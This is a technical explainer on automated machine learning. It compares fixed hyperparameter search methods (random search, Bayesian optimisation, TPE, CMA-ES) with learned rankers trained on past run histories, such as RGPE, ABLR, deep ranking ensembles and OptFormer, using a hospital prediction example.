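# Learned versus fixed search methods in automated machine learning

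## Fixed and learned ways of searching for a machine-learning configuration

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is the use of software to choose a machine-learning model and its settings for a given problem. Most learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the depth of a decision tree or the learning rate of a neural network. Good values differ between datasets and can seldom be derived from theory, so AutoML software tries some, scores the results and keeps the best. The rule that decides what to try next is called the search method. Designers can write a fixed rule or have software learn one from the results of earlier searches. Experiments are needed to determine how much learning the rule helps. The answer also bears on a wider dispute about self-improving software, because software that improves its own search method seems, at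 first sight, to be improving itself.

### One dataset and 200 runs

Suppose a hospital has a table of patient records and wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It can train and score up to 200 models. TabArena, a public benchmark for models of tabular data (data in rows and columns), provides a realistic list of candidates. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (Witting, Yan and Viering, 2026) used 3,623 candidates from TabArena, covering 23 algorithms, with their scores on 51 datasets. The paper gave each search method 200 tries per dataset. The hospital's table can be treated as a 52nd dataset.

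A few words need fixed meanings. A *task* is a dataset together with the score that a good model should achieve on it. A *configuration* is one complete choice that a computer can train and score: for instance XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, with a given tree depth, learning rate and so on. A *run* is one training and scoring of one configuration on one task, and the *budget* here is 200 runs. *Regret* is the gap between the best score available in the list and the score of the best configuration found so far. Witting and colleagues compute it as

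regret(n) = max over all λ of P_test(λ) − P_test(λ̂ₙ)

where λ is a configuration, P_test(λ) is its score on data that the search never touches, and λ̂ₙ is the configuration with the best validation score among the first n runs. The two sets of data matter because a configuration can win on the validation data by luck. Regret in this sense can even rise from one run to the next. The hospital could never compute it, since that would take all 3,623 runs. Researchers can, because TabArena already stores the scores and a "run" in their experiments is a lookup.

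If the hospital has settled on XGBoost and only wants good settings for it, its task is *hyperparameter optimisation* (HPO). *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes HPO as optimising a "response function" from settings to performance. The function has no usable formula, and each evaluation requires training the model, which is itself an optimisation problem. In the paper's example, training ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, on a small image dataset takes more than two hours on one rented cloud machine.

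If the hospital wants to choose the algorithm as well, the problem becomes *combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation* (CASH). Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave it its formal definition:

(A\*, λ\*) ∈ argmin over A ∈ 𝒜, λ ∈ Λ_A of (1/k) Σᵢ L(A_λ, Dᵢ^train, Dᵢ^valid)

The expression defines CASH as finding the algorithm A, and the settings λ for A, that give the lowest average loss L over k splits of the data into training and validation parts. HPO is the same expression with A held constant. Thornton and colleagues also pointed out that CASH reduces to one large HPO problem if the choice of algorithm is treated as another setting, at the root of a tree of settings. Most of the other settings then apply on only one branch. A neural network, for example, has no setting for tree depth.

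XGBoost has 11 settings in the experiments of Witting and colleagues, while a description that covers all 23 algorithms takes 475 numbers, most of them inactive for any given configuration. The budget also has a different effect in each case. Their XGBoost list has 201 entries, so 200 runs cover all but one of them and every method finishes with nearly the same result. The methods differ in how early they find a good configuration, so the study averages regret over the whole search. CASH also extends beyond tabular data. Ferreira (2025), in *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*, treats choosing a pretrained neural network and the settings for adapting it as the same kind of problem, and counts over 700 candidate image classifiers in a single software library.

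### Rules that stay the same from task to task

The simplest search method is *random search*, which draws configurations at random until the budget runs out. If a fraction p of the list is good enough, the chance that K draws include at least one good configuration is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the hospital, 200 draws have about an 87% chance of including a configuration from the best 1% of the list, but only a 5.5% chance of including the single best one.

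Random search chooses each configuration without using the results of earlier trials. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why it still beats grid search, the older method of trying every combination of chosen values. Usually only a few settings matter much for a given dataset, and nobody knows beforehand which. A grid of nine trials over two settings tests only three values of each, whereas nine random trials test nine. On neural networks with 32 settings, random search matched an expert's combination of manual tuning and grid search on four of seven datasets and beat it on one. Bergstra and Bengio proposed random search as the baseline for more elaborate methods, and it is still used that way.

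*Bayesian optimisation* uses the scores as they come in. DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo this way. The loop goes as follows:

1. Run a few configurations to get some scores.
2. Fit a *surrogate model* to those scores. This is a cheap model that predicts, for every untried configuration, a score μ and an uncertainty σ.
3. Apply an *acquisition rule*, which turns each pair of μ and σ into one number, and pick the configuration with the highest number.
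4. Run it, add its score to the record, refit the surrogate and repeat until the budget is gone.

The most common acquisition rule is *expected improvement*. If P\* is the best score so far and the surrogate's predictions follow a normal distribution, then

EI(λ) = (μ(λ) − P\*) Φ(Z) + σ(λ) φ(Z), with Z = (μ(λ) − P\*) / σ(λ)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. The left-hand term rewards a high prediction and the right-hand term rewards uncertainty. Say the hospital's best accuracy so far is 0.85. One untried configuration has a predicted accuracy of 0.86 with σ = 0.01, and another has 0.84 with σ = 0.04. Their expected improvements are 0.0108 and 0.0115, so the rule picks the configuration with the *lower* prediction, because it has more room to surprise.

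Versions of the loop differ mainly in the surrogate. The traditional choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts a configuration's score from the scores of similar configurations and is less certain the further it is from them. SMAC, one of the two methods that Thornton and colleagues used, instead uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and takes the spread of their predictions as σ. Random forests work better than Gaussian processes when there are many settings or when some settings are not numeric. SMAC also picks every second configuration at random, in case the surrogate's predictions are misleading.

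The other method in *Auto-WEKA* was the *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE), which James Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011 and which the tuning packages Hyperopt and Optuna offer. TPE models the configurations given their scores, rather than the scores given the configurations. It splits the runs so far into a better group (the top 15%, in the original version) and a worse group, and estimates how densely each group fills different parts of the search space. It then draws candidates from the better group's density and runs the one with the highest ratio of "better" density to "worse" density. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, notes that this ratio ranks candidates by their probability of improving on a threshold, regardless of the size of the improvement, and that TPE therefore tends to search close to configurations that have already worked.

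*CMA-ES*, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works in generations, as Hansen describes in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016). In each generation, it samples a batch of points from a multivariate normal distribution, moves the distribution's centre to a weighted average of the best points, and adjusts its shape and width so that the next batch spreads further in directions that have led to better points. It handles only continuous numbers, so it could tune XGBoost's learning rate but has no natural way to pick one of 23 algorithms.

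### What carries over to the next dataset

Bayesian optimisation, TPE and CMA-ES are *fixed search methods*, meaning that results from the current task guide their choices but results from earlier tasks do not alter them. All three learn during the hospital's 200 runs, but a surrogate fitted to the hospital's scores is of no further use once the search ends. The search on dataset 53 starts from the same state as the search on dataset 52 and uses the same rule for learning.

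A *learned search method* has parameters or code that somebody has fitted to results from earlier tasks. Its raw material is the *run history*, the stored record of configurations, tasks, scores, costs and failures. The commonest component is a *ranker*, a model trained on the run history that orders untried configurations by their expected worth on a new task. Beyond that lie systems that change the procedure by which the search method comes about, for instance by rewriting the code that trains the ranker. On the hospital's problem the three compare like this:

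| System | Before run 1 | During the 200 runs | What dataset 53 inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation (learning within a task) | No scores | The surrogate changes after every run | Nothing |
| Ranker (learning across tasks) | An ordering based on 51 earlier datasets | The ordering may change as scores arrive | A ranker refitted to 52 datasets |
| System that changes the procedure | A ranker from the current training code | As for any ranker | Possibly new training code, and a ranker from it |

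The crudest possible ranker averages each configuration's score over the 51 earlier datasets and goes down the list. Witting and colleagues propose something only slightly more elaborate. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation describes a configuration to the surrogate by its settings. They describe it by its past scores instead, and fit a linear model:

predicted score on the new task = w₁ × (score on task 1) + … + w₅₁ × (score on task 51)

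The hospital's own runs determine the weights. If configurations that did well on dataset 7 also do well on the hospital's table, w₇ goes up. Weights can be negative, and roughly half of them were in the CASH experiments. The loop and the expected-improvement formula stay the same, and knowledge from earlier tasks enters only through the inputs. One system can therefore learn both within a task and across tasks, and many practical systems do.

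This method needs a table of past scores covering every configuration on every earlier dataset, about 185,000 scores for TabArena. These scores help only when the new task is related to earlier ones, as Vanschoren (2018) notes in *Meta-Learning*, a survey of the field.

Some systems are harder to classify. *Meta Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, and keeps its weights frozen. The network takes past runs as labelled examples in its input and predicts how other configurations will perform. It has not been fitted to earlier searches, but its choices depend on them. A workable test is whether the next choice would change if the records of all earlier tasks, and anything fitted to them, were deleted. It would not change for Bayesian optimisation, but it would for a ranker and for the frozen network, so it seems fair to count the network together with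 its records as a learned search method.

Improving the search method, as opposed to the configurations it finds, goes by the name of *meta-optimisation*. Training a ranker is already a case of it. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Automated Algorithm Design*, survey the more ambitious versions, which share a two-level scheme. At the lower level an optimiser works on a problem. At the upper level a "policy", usually a neural network, receives a summary of how the optimiser is getting on and issues a design for it. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the average gain over a set of N practice problems:

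J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ perf(A, ωᵢᵗ, fᵢ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, A for the optimiser, fᵢ for the i-th practice problem and ωᵢᵗ for the design the policy issues at step t. To issue a design, the policy may pick an optimiser from a pool, set an existing optimiser's parameters, propose the next points itself, or generate a whole new algorithm. If the policy only sets the optimiser's parameters, the two together form one learned search method. A policy that generates algorithms is better described as a procedure for producing search methods, and training changes that procedure.

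For the hospital, a system of this kind might edit the script that trains the ranker, for example to give more weight to recent runs. It would train a ranker with the edited script on some of the 51 old datasets, test that ranker on the rest, and keep the edit if average regret fell. The program that proposes the edits stays the same unless something else edits it, and much of the argument about recursion is about whether anything does.

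### Earlier attempts to learn across tasks

The idea of learning how to search is decades old. In 1976 John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem, which is to predict from measurable features of a problem which of several algorithms will do best on it. In 1983 Tom Mitchell and colleagues described LEX, a program that learned better heuristics by running a problem-solver and generalising from examples collected from its attempts. Franceschi and colleagues see some of the basic ideas of model-based tuning in LEX.

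Average rankings are the next simplest method. As Vanschoren describes it, a researcher ranks a set of configurations on each past dataset, averages the ranks, and tries the top few in order on the new dataset. When time is limited, rankings that also favor short training times lead to near-optimal models much sooner. Active testing, a refinement from 2012, updates the order as new results come in. It starts with the best configuration overall, then repeatedly tries the one that has most clearly beaten the current best on similar datasets. Two datasets count as similar if the configurations tried so far have performed alike on both.

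Another line of work kept Bayesian optimisation but improved its starting point. In a *warm start*, the first few runs use configurations that did well on similar datasets, as judged by features such as the number of rows, columns and classes. The AutoML system auto-sklearn used this method in 2015. Its second version dropped the comparison of datasets and began every search with the same *portfolio*, a short list of configurations that complement one another. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) describes the usual way to build a portfolio, which is to take a table of past scores and repeatedly add the configuration that most improves the best member's score, averaged across datasets. TabRepo, a later project, did this with 1,310 configurations on 200 datasets, and the AutoML package AutoGluon has used the resulting list as its default since version 1.0.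 A portfolio is a simple learned search method. All the learning happens beforehand, so the hospital would just try the listed configurations in order.

Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, learned the entire search rule. They trained a recurrent neural network that, at each step, takes in the last point tried and its score, updates its memory and outputs the next point to try. The method has no separate surrogate or acquisition rule. The network was trained on artificial functions drawn from a Gaussian process. In one version, training minimised the sum of the function values at all the points tried, so every step of the search counted towards the training objective.

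On new functions of the same kind, a Bayesian optimiser given the true parameters of that process was among the best methods in low dimensions, but the networks outperformed it from about six dimensions upwards. The networks also chose each point far faster. However, Chen and colleagues trained them for searches of up to 100 steps and claimed good performance only up to that length. The hospital has 200 runs available, so it would have to retrain such a network for the longer search.

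These systems are now historical, but parts of them are still in use. Average rankings and active testing serve as baselines in the 2026 experiments on TabArena. Successors to the fully learned optimiser include OptFormer, a text model pretrained on logs of past optimisation, and PFNs4BO, which pretrains a network on synthetic optimisation problems. Researchers are also still developing portfolios. Chistyakov and colleagues select theirs from 4,000 configurations using 4,000 artificial datasets, so they are no longer limited by the number of past tasks available.

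## Training a ranker on past runs

A ranker learns from the history of past runs, so the first decision is what to store about each run. Recovering a missing field later requires repeating the run, and a ranker is meant to reduce the number of runs.

### What to record

Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, use a history of more than nine million runs. Each entry holds a description of the dataset, the algorithm, its settings and the score. A model can learn from such entries to predict scores from settings.

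Estevanell-Valladares, Estévez-Velarde and colleagues (2025), in *XAutoLM*, needed more. Their system chooses a language model and the settings for fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular job), and such runs are slow and often crash. They also store the evaluation time, and the machine's processor cores, memory and graphics memory. A full record for one of the hospital's runs might look like this:

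| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | XGBoost, depth 6, learning rate 0.05, all other active settings, software version | Input to the ranker |
| Task | Dataset and its version, number of rows and classes, metric, data split | Shows which scores are comparable |
| Score | Validation score for each split | What the ranker learns to predict |
| Cost | 41 seconds, 2 GB of memory, type of machine | Allows ranking by gain per hour |
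| Seed | 17 | Separates luck from quality |
| Status | Finished, out of memory, timed out, other error | Marks configurations to avoid |
| Origin | Random search | Shows why this configuration got a run at all |

Failures belong in the history partly because there are so many of them. In four 48-hour searches, one for each of four text-classification datasets, Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues logged 932 attempts, and 716 of them failed through errors such as running out of memory or time. Their optimiser draws configurations from a probability distribution P, and before a new search starts it adjusts P once for every old record i:

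for a success: P ← (1 − α)P + αPᵢ

for a failure: P ← (1 + α)P − αPᵢ

Pᵢ is the distribution induced by the configuration in record i, so successes draw the search towards similar configurations and failures push it away from them. The strength of this effect, α, shrinks as exp(−βd), where d is the distance between the old task and the new one and β is the decay rate. For successes, α also depends on how good the result was. A failure is informative only when the hardware is known, since a model that runs out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card may run on a 40-gigabyte one.

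The configuration field needs structure. *OmniPred* (2024) describes the format of Vizier, Google's tuning service, in which every setting has a type (continuous, integer, ordered list or category) and can have child settings. For instance, "beta" exists only if the training method is Adam. In a flat table that stored a zero for every inactive setting, a setting that doesn't apply would look the same as one set to zero.

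The origin field, which records the algorithm that chose each configuration, is easy to forget. *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) used about 750,000 past searches from Vizier, but the logs held too little information about which algorithm had chosen the configurations. The researchers had to treat the whole collection as the work of one randomly mixed algorithm.

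Random seeds affect rankings most on easy datasets, where nearly every algorithm does equally well and chance decides the order. Kedziora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *On Taking Advantage of Opportunistic Meta-knowledge to Reduce Configuration Spaces*, ranked 30 algorithms on 20 datasets and noted that the algorithms performed almost equally well on some of them. Averaging rankings from such datasets with the others makes the whole history of past runs less informative. Repeating a few runs with different seeds shows how large the chance differences are.

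Kedziora and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a history. The "opportunistic" method used whatever earlier AutoML searches had left behind. The "systematic" method ran every algorithm on every dataset under the same cross-validation, which gave even coverage but only of each algorithm's default settings. Both could improve later searches, typically more when the earlier tasks were more relevant. Leftover logs require no extra runs and cover many settings, but unevenly, because a search does most of its runs where scores already look good. This problem gets worse when the ranker itself chose those runs.

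### Putting scores on one scale

An accuracy of 0.85 may be excellent on one dataset and worse than always guessing the most common class on another. Regression errors are measured in units that vary by task, such as dollars or degrees. A model trained on raw scores would use much of its capacity to predict which tasks are hard, which doesn't help choose a configuration.

The commonest remedy is to standardise each task separately, which means subtracting the task's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018), in *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, do this. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), a survey, describes a more drastic method, which replaces each score y by the share of the task's N scores that are no higher:

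F(y) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ≤ y]

Dividing each run's rank by the number of runs turns scores of 0.20, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 into 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. This prevents one very poor run from shrinking the differences between the others, as it would under standardising. However, the transformed values don't show that the best three runs were almost equally good.

Scaling can also leak information. Results tables often set the best score on a task to 1 and the median to 0, which is harmless once the search is over. Witting and colleagues note that a search method must not have access to these values during the search, because these values reveal how good the best available score is. During the search, they scale by the "dummy score", the error from always predicting the average or the most common class. If 20% of the hospital's patients return within a month, predicting that nobody returns gives an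 error of 20%, so a model with an error of 15% has a scaled error of 0.75. The hospital can calculate the dummy score before its first run, but it has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the runs so far, and those estimates shift as more runs come in.

A gap in the table of past scores can mean that nobody tried the configuration, that it crashed, or that the algorithm can't handle that kind of task. These cases call for different treatment. A crash is a result, and the dummy score is a reasonable value for it because a crashed run leaves the user no better off than guessing. The configuration's average score on other tasks would be too high, since it probably crashed on the large tasks. In the few cases where an algorithm can't handle the task, the TabArena leaderboard fills in the score of a random forest. Witting and colleagues replaced those scores with the dummy score too.

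If nobody has tried a configuration on a task, a ranker that learns from separate records can skip the missing score, but one that needs a complete table requires an estimate. One way to produce it is *matrix factorisation*, which gives each task t and each configuration λ a short list of numbers, z_t and z_λ, and adjusts them until the products z_t · z_λ match the known scores. The same product then estimates each missing score.

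### Ways to describe a configuration or a task

A ranker needs its inputs as numbers, and three kinds of description are in use.

| Description | Example | What it requires | Can it cover a configuration that nobody has run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter values | Depth 6, learning rate 0.05 | One encoding for all algorithms | Yes |
| Dataset meta-features | 8,000 rows, 2 classes, 20% positive | A dataset to measure | Only together with a description of the configuration |
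| Past scores | 0.81 on task 1, 0.67 on task 2 and so on | A score on every earlier task | No |

*Hyperparameter values* are the usual inputs to the ranker. They work well when there are few hyperparameters and similar configurations give similar results, but are less effective in combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization (CASH). Most inputs there are inactive in any one run, so each run provides information about only a few of them.

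*Meta-features* describe the task. Garouani and Barhrhouj use four kinds: general properties such as the number of rows, statistical measures such as the skewness of the columns, measures from information theory such as entropy, and the accuracy of very simple classifiers ("landmarks"). They then find the earlier datasets closest to the new one and learn only from those. Other kinds of data need other features. For tasks in which a language model writes text, Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues measure the lengths of prompts and answers and how many words in the answers are new. Before the first run on a new task, a ranker has no scores to use, so it needs meta-features to tailor its first suggestion to the task. Ferreira trained such "zero-shot" models to choose pretrained image classifiers and their settings. But Feurer and colleagues point out that much of what people tune, such as a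 simulation or a test of two versions of a website, has no dataset.

*Past scores* describe a configuration by its results on earlier tasks, as in the linear model of Witting and colleagues. Two configurations with quite different settings but the same results get the same description, and a neural network can be compared directly with a decision tree. The idea comes from recommender systems, with tasks corresponding to users, configurations to films, and scores to ratings. In a small example of the arithmetic, four configurations have scores on two earlier tasks, and two of them, A and B, have also been run on a new task.

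| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Past average | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | ? |
| D | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | ? |

The model has one weight for each earlier task, and the two runs give two equations:

0.90w₁ + 0.50w₂ = 0.58

0.60w₁ + 0.80w₂ = 0.76

Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, fits both exactly with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8. The predictions for the other two configurations are then

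C: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82

D: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67

The weighted model ranks C first because B beat A on both the new task and task 2, and C did best on task 2. Ranking by past average would put D first.

Real cases are less tidy. The hospital has 51 earlier tasks, so after ten runs infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Witting and colleagues first tried plain least squares on compressed score vectors and saw the prediction error peak sharply when the number of runs equalled the number of inputs. The example, with two runs and two tasks, sits exactly at that point. *Ridge regression* avoids the peak by adding a penalty on large weights:

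minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + ρ Σₜ wₜ²

Here yᵢ is the score of run i on the new task and xᵢ is its list of past scores. In the example, setting ρ = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.34 and 0.59 and the predictions to 0.70 for C and 0.68 for D. C still ranks first, but by much less, which seems about right after only two runs. Witting and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which sets the strength of the penalty from the data after every run and also gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

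With this description, the ranker can suggest only configurations already in the table, even if a better one lies between two of them. Adding a configuration means running it on every earlier task. Witting and colleagues therefore recommend the method for popular search spaces, where many people can use the same table, and not for a space that somebody will search only a few times.

### Losses on scores, pairs and lists

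Training adjusts a model to minimize a *loss*, and the choice of loss determines which mistakes are penalized. Let sᵢ be the model's output for configuration i, and let yᵢ be that configuration's actual result on the same task.

A *pointwise* loss treats each configuration separately:

L = (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

The target yᵢ can be the score itself or the configuration's rank.

A *pairwise* loss takes two configurations from one task, where i did better than j:

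L = log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores i higher than j by 1, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores j higher by 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so adding 100 to both does not change it.

A *listwise* loss takes all N configurations from one task at once. Number them from best to worst by their actual results, so that s₁ is the model's output for the true best. The version that Khazi, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Deep Ranking Ensembles for Hyperparameter Optimization*, recommend is

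L = − Σₖ w(k) · log[ exp(sₖ) / (exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(s_N)) ], with w(k) = 1 / log(k + 1)

For k = 1, the fraction in the square brackets can be read as the probability of picking the true best from the whole list. For k = 2, it is the probability of picking the true second-best from the rest, and so on. The factor w(k) gives more weight to mistakes near the top, so first place counts about 3.5 times as much as tenth and 6.7 times as much as hundredth.

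Order can matter more than the exact score because a search only needs to find the best configuration. Suppose C and D score 0.82 and 0.67 on the new task. One model predicted 0.74 for C and 0.75 for D, with a total squared error of 0.013. Another predicted 0.52 and 0.37, with a total squared error of 0.18, about 14 times larger. A search using the first model would run D, while a search using the second would run C, the better configuration.

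Ranking losses also remove much of the scaling problem, since they compare configurations only within a task. Khazi and colleagues compared the losses on HPO-B, a public collection of past scores with 16 search spaces. Every ranking loss beat ordinary regression on the scores. The pairwise loss did better than the pointwise one, and the weighted listwise loss did best.

Training on order alone treats a gap of 0.001 between first and second place the same as a gap of 0.1, so the model can learn to reproduce differences that are only noise. If the records include runs with several seeds, the builder can leave out pairs whose difference is smaller than the usual difference between seeds. A ranking also can't show whether an extra 0.01 of accuracy is worth ten times the computing time, so anyone who has to make that trade-off needs predicted scores as well.

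### Designs for the model

*RGPE*, the ranking-weighted Gaussian process ensemble of Feurer and colleagues, keeps one model per task. Every earlier search leaves behind a Gaussian process fitted to its own results, and these models never change. The new task gets a Gaussian process of its own, refitted after every run. The prediction is a weighted sum of all of them, and the weights come from a contest:

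1. Take the configurations already run on the new task.
2. Draw one set of plausible scores for them from each model.
3. Count the pairs that each model puts in the wrong order.
4. Give a point to the model with the fewest wrong pairs, and give ties to the new task's own model if it is among the leaders.
5. Repeat many times. A model's weight is its share of the points.

The new task's own model was trained on the new task's results, so the method tests it on each configuration with that configuration left out of the training data. In the small example, B beat A on the new task, which a model of task 2 predicts correctly but a model of task 1 does not. If these were the only two models and their predictions were certain, task 2 would receive all the weight, and C would again come first.

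This contest is less reliable when the history is large, because useless models can do well by chance and reduce the weight given to good ones. With five runs on the new task, a model that orders them at random has a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order exactly right. If the history contains 200 such models, the chance that at least one gets it right exceeds 80%. Feurer and colleagues therefore discard any model whose typical number of errors is clearly above that of the new task's own model. If the earlier tasks don't help, most of the weight goes to the new task's own model and the method behaves much like ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

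RGPE is attractive mainly because stored models can go straight into the ensemble. It requires no meta-features. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting 49 separate models to 50 runs each takes about 2,400 times less computation than fitting one model to all 2,450 runs. Fitting is still slow when a single task has many runs. Witting and colleagues estimate about six hours to fit one Gaussian process to 3,623 configurations, and several days to fit the forty or so they would need.

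Researchers disagree about whether the weights in such an ensemble should be allowed to be negative. RGPE doesn't allow it, so if every model ranks one configuration above another, the ensemble does too. Trinkle, Ha and Chan (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation*, compared several ways of weighting Gaussian processes on nine benchmarks, and methods restricted to positive weights mostly did better. Witting and colleagues found the opposite in CASH. When they gave RGPE's weighting rule the true past scores instead of model predictions, it did about as well as their linear model on the XGBoost list but much worse on the full list of 23 algorithms. They suggest the linear model did better because it could give dissimilar tasks negative weights.

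The two studies differ in their search spaces and in what the weights apply to, so both may be right. An earlier task's Gaussian process is only an estimate, and subtracting a poor estimate probably adds more noise than subtracting a measured score. Trinkle and colleagues also tested rules for switching back to ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the history makes the search worse than having no history (*negative transfer*), with mixed results.

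*ABLR*, adaptive Bayesian linear regression, shares one neural network among all tasks. Perrone, Jenatton and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Adaptive Bayesian Linear Regression for Scalable Bayesian Optimization with Warm Start*, feed a configuration's settings x into a network with three hidden layers of 50 units, which turns them into a list of features φ(x). Each task t then has its own linear "head", a set of weights w_t on those features:

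score on task t = w_t · φ(x) + noise

Training fits the network and the noise levels together by maximising the probability of all the recorded scores, averaged over the possible values of each w_t. This forces the network to find features that are useful on every task. *Hyperparameter Transfer Learning with Adaptive Complexity* (2021) explains that, for a new task, the builder keeps the trained network and adds a new head, which can be fitted with a few runs.

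ABLR suits large histories because its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of runs. Perrone and colleagues trained it on about 750,000 runs of random forests across 30 datasets, far more than a Gaussian process can handle. Adding heads for training accuracy and computing time sped up their search for good validation accuracy. On artificial functions, adding a description of the task brought no clear gain. *Adaptive Bayesian Linear Regression for Automated Machine Learning* (2019) does use meta-features, and combines them with a learned list of numbers for each pipeline (a fixed sequence of processing steps and a model).

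Like ABLR, the past-score model puts a Bayesian linear head on a list of features, but its features are past scores and need no training. Witting and colleagues tried ABLR's type of head on past scores and got practically the same results as with their own, so the choice between the two methods depends on the features. ABLR can assess configurations that nobody has run, as long as all tasks share the same settings. Past scores work across any mixture of algorithms, provided the table of scores is complete.

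*Deep ranking ensembles*, the method of Khazi and colleagues, are the most direct application of ranking losses. Ten small networks each score configurations, and another network produces the meta-features, using past runs as its input in place of the dataset. One training step goes like this:

1. Pick an earlier task and one of the ten networks at random.
2. Draw 100 configurations from that task, with their scores, and set 20 of them aside.
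3. Feed those 20 to the meta-feature network, which condenses them into 16 numbers describing the task.
4. Feed the settings of the remaining 80, together with the 16 numbers, to the scoring network.
5. Compute the weighted listwise loss on the 80 outputs and adjust both networks to reduce it.

Because the 20 runs are kept separate from the 80, the meta-features must describe general properties of the task. On a new task, the runs so far replace the 20, and the scoring networks are trained further after every run. Khazi and colleagues found that both the meta-features and the further training were important for good results.

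A ranking loss fixes the order of the outputs but not their scale, so one network may produce values around 3 and another around 300. The method therefore converts each network's outputs to ranks before averaging. The average of the ten ranks is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. In a demonstration on shifted sine waves, an untrained ensemble needed eight observations to find an optimum, whereas one trained on five other waves needed four, including three random starting points. This design makes sense when only order matters and the history is large enough to train neural networks. Like ABLR, it needs a common set of settings, so it uses a separate ranker for each search space in HPO-B.

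*OptFormer*, the system of Chen, Song and colleagues, removes that restriction by turning the history into text. Each search becomes one sequence that starts with the task's name, the metric, and the name and range of every setting, followed by the runs in order. Numbers become integers from 0 to 999 according to their position in the allowed range. For example, a learning rate of 0.0021 in a range from 0.000001 to 0.01 becomes 831 on a logarithmic scale. A 250-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then learns to predict the next item in the sequence. Because it learns to predict both settings and scores, it can propose configurations and also act as a surrogate.

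Since everything is text, searches with different settings can all go into the same training set. This set consisted of the 750,000 Vizier searches, with an average of 300 runs each, plus 20 million searches that the researchers generated by running seven known search algorithms on public benchmarks. For the generated searches, the text includes the name of the algorithm, and the trained model can imitate any of the seven on request. The time the model takes to propose a configuration grows in proportion to the number of runs so far, whereas the time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of that number.

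Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to copy a search method can at best perform as well as that method. To get around this limit, they draw 100 proposals from the model, use the same model to predict a score distribution for each, and run the proposal with the highest expected improvement.

Among later systems, *OmniPred* only predicts scores, using a language model trained on tuning histories from Vizier. *GRPOformer* (2025) trains with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of attempts and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. Its performance is therefore not limited by the quality of old logs, as it would be with imitation. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) tests agents built on general-purpose language models, which propose settings for one run after another. The builder of such an agent doesn't need a run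 history, but the agent relies on whatever its language model's training data happened to contain about tuning.

Someone building a ranker for one stable search space, with a complete table, has little reason to start with anything more complex than the linear model on past scores. The text-based designs are worth considering when the history mixes many search spaces, but they need far more data.

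### From a ranking to the next run

Running configurations in ranked order, the obvious way to use a ranker, can do worse than random search. Witting and colleagues found this on the XGBoost list when they ranked configurations by past average. They suspect that the top of the list held many similar configurations that were good for the same reason. If that reason doesn't apply to the new task, all of them perform poorly, and each one uses up a run. Kedziora and colleagues had seen something similar with whole algorithms. Devoting a search entirely to the top-ranked algorithm was often the best choice, but when it was the wrong choice the results were very poor, so searching a handful of algorithms was safer.

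Running similar configurations also gives a ranker little information, even if it learns from each result. Suppose the search in the small example starts with D, the leader by past average, which scores 0.67. A, B and C are tied for second. If A runs next and scores 0.58, the weights are again 0.2 and 0.8, and the model correctly predicts 0.82 for C. But if luck raises A's score by 0.02, to 0.60, the weights become 0.38 and 0.51, and the prediction for C drops to 0.65. The search would then wrongly rank D above C. This happens because A and D have nearly the same profile on the earlier tasks, so the prediction depends on the small difference between them. If B runs second instead and luck raises its score by 0.02, the prediction for C only moves from 0.82 to 0.85.

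*Expected improvement* deals with this by favoring configurations whose predictions are more uncertain. It works with any ranker that supplies a spread as well as a prediction. RGPE, ABLR and the Bayesian linear model supply both in units of score. Deep ranking ensembles supply them in ranks, so the rule measures how many places a configuration might gain on the best one so far. Khazi and colleagues compared expected improvement with a simpler rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty, and with always running the configuration that had the best average rank. Expected improvement did best, and the average-rank rule, which ignores uncertainty, did worst.

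Some rankers give no usable uncertainty, matrix factorisation among them. For these, Witting and colleagues borrow *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), a rule that search engines use to avoid showing ten versions of the same page:

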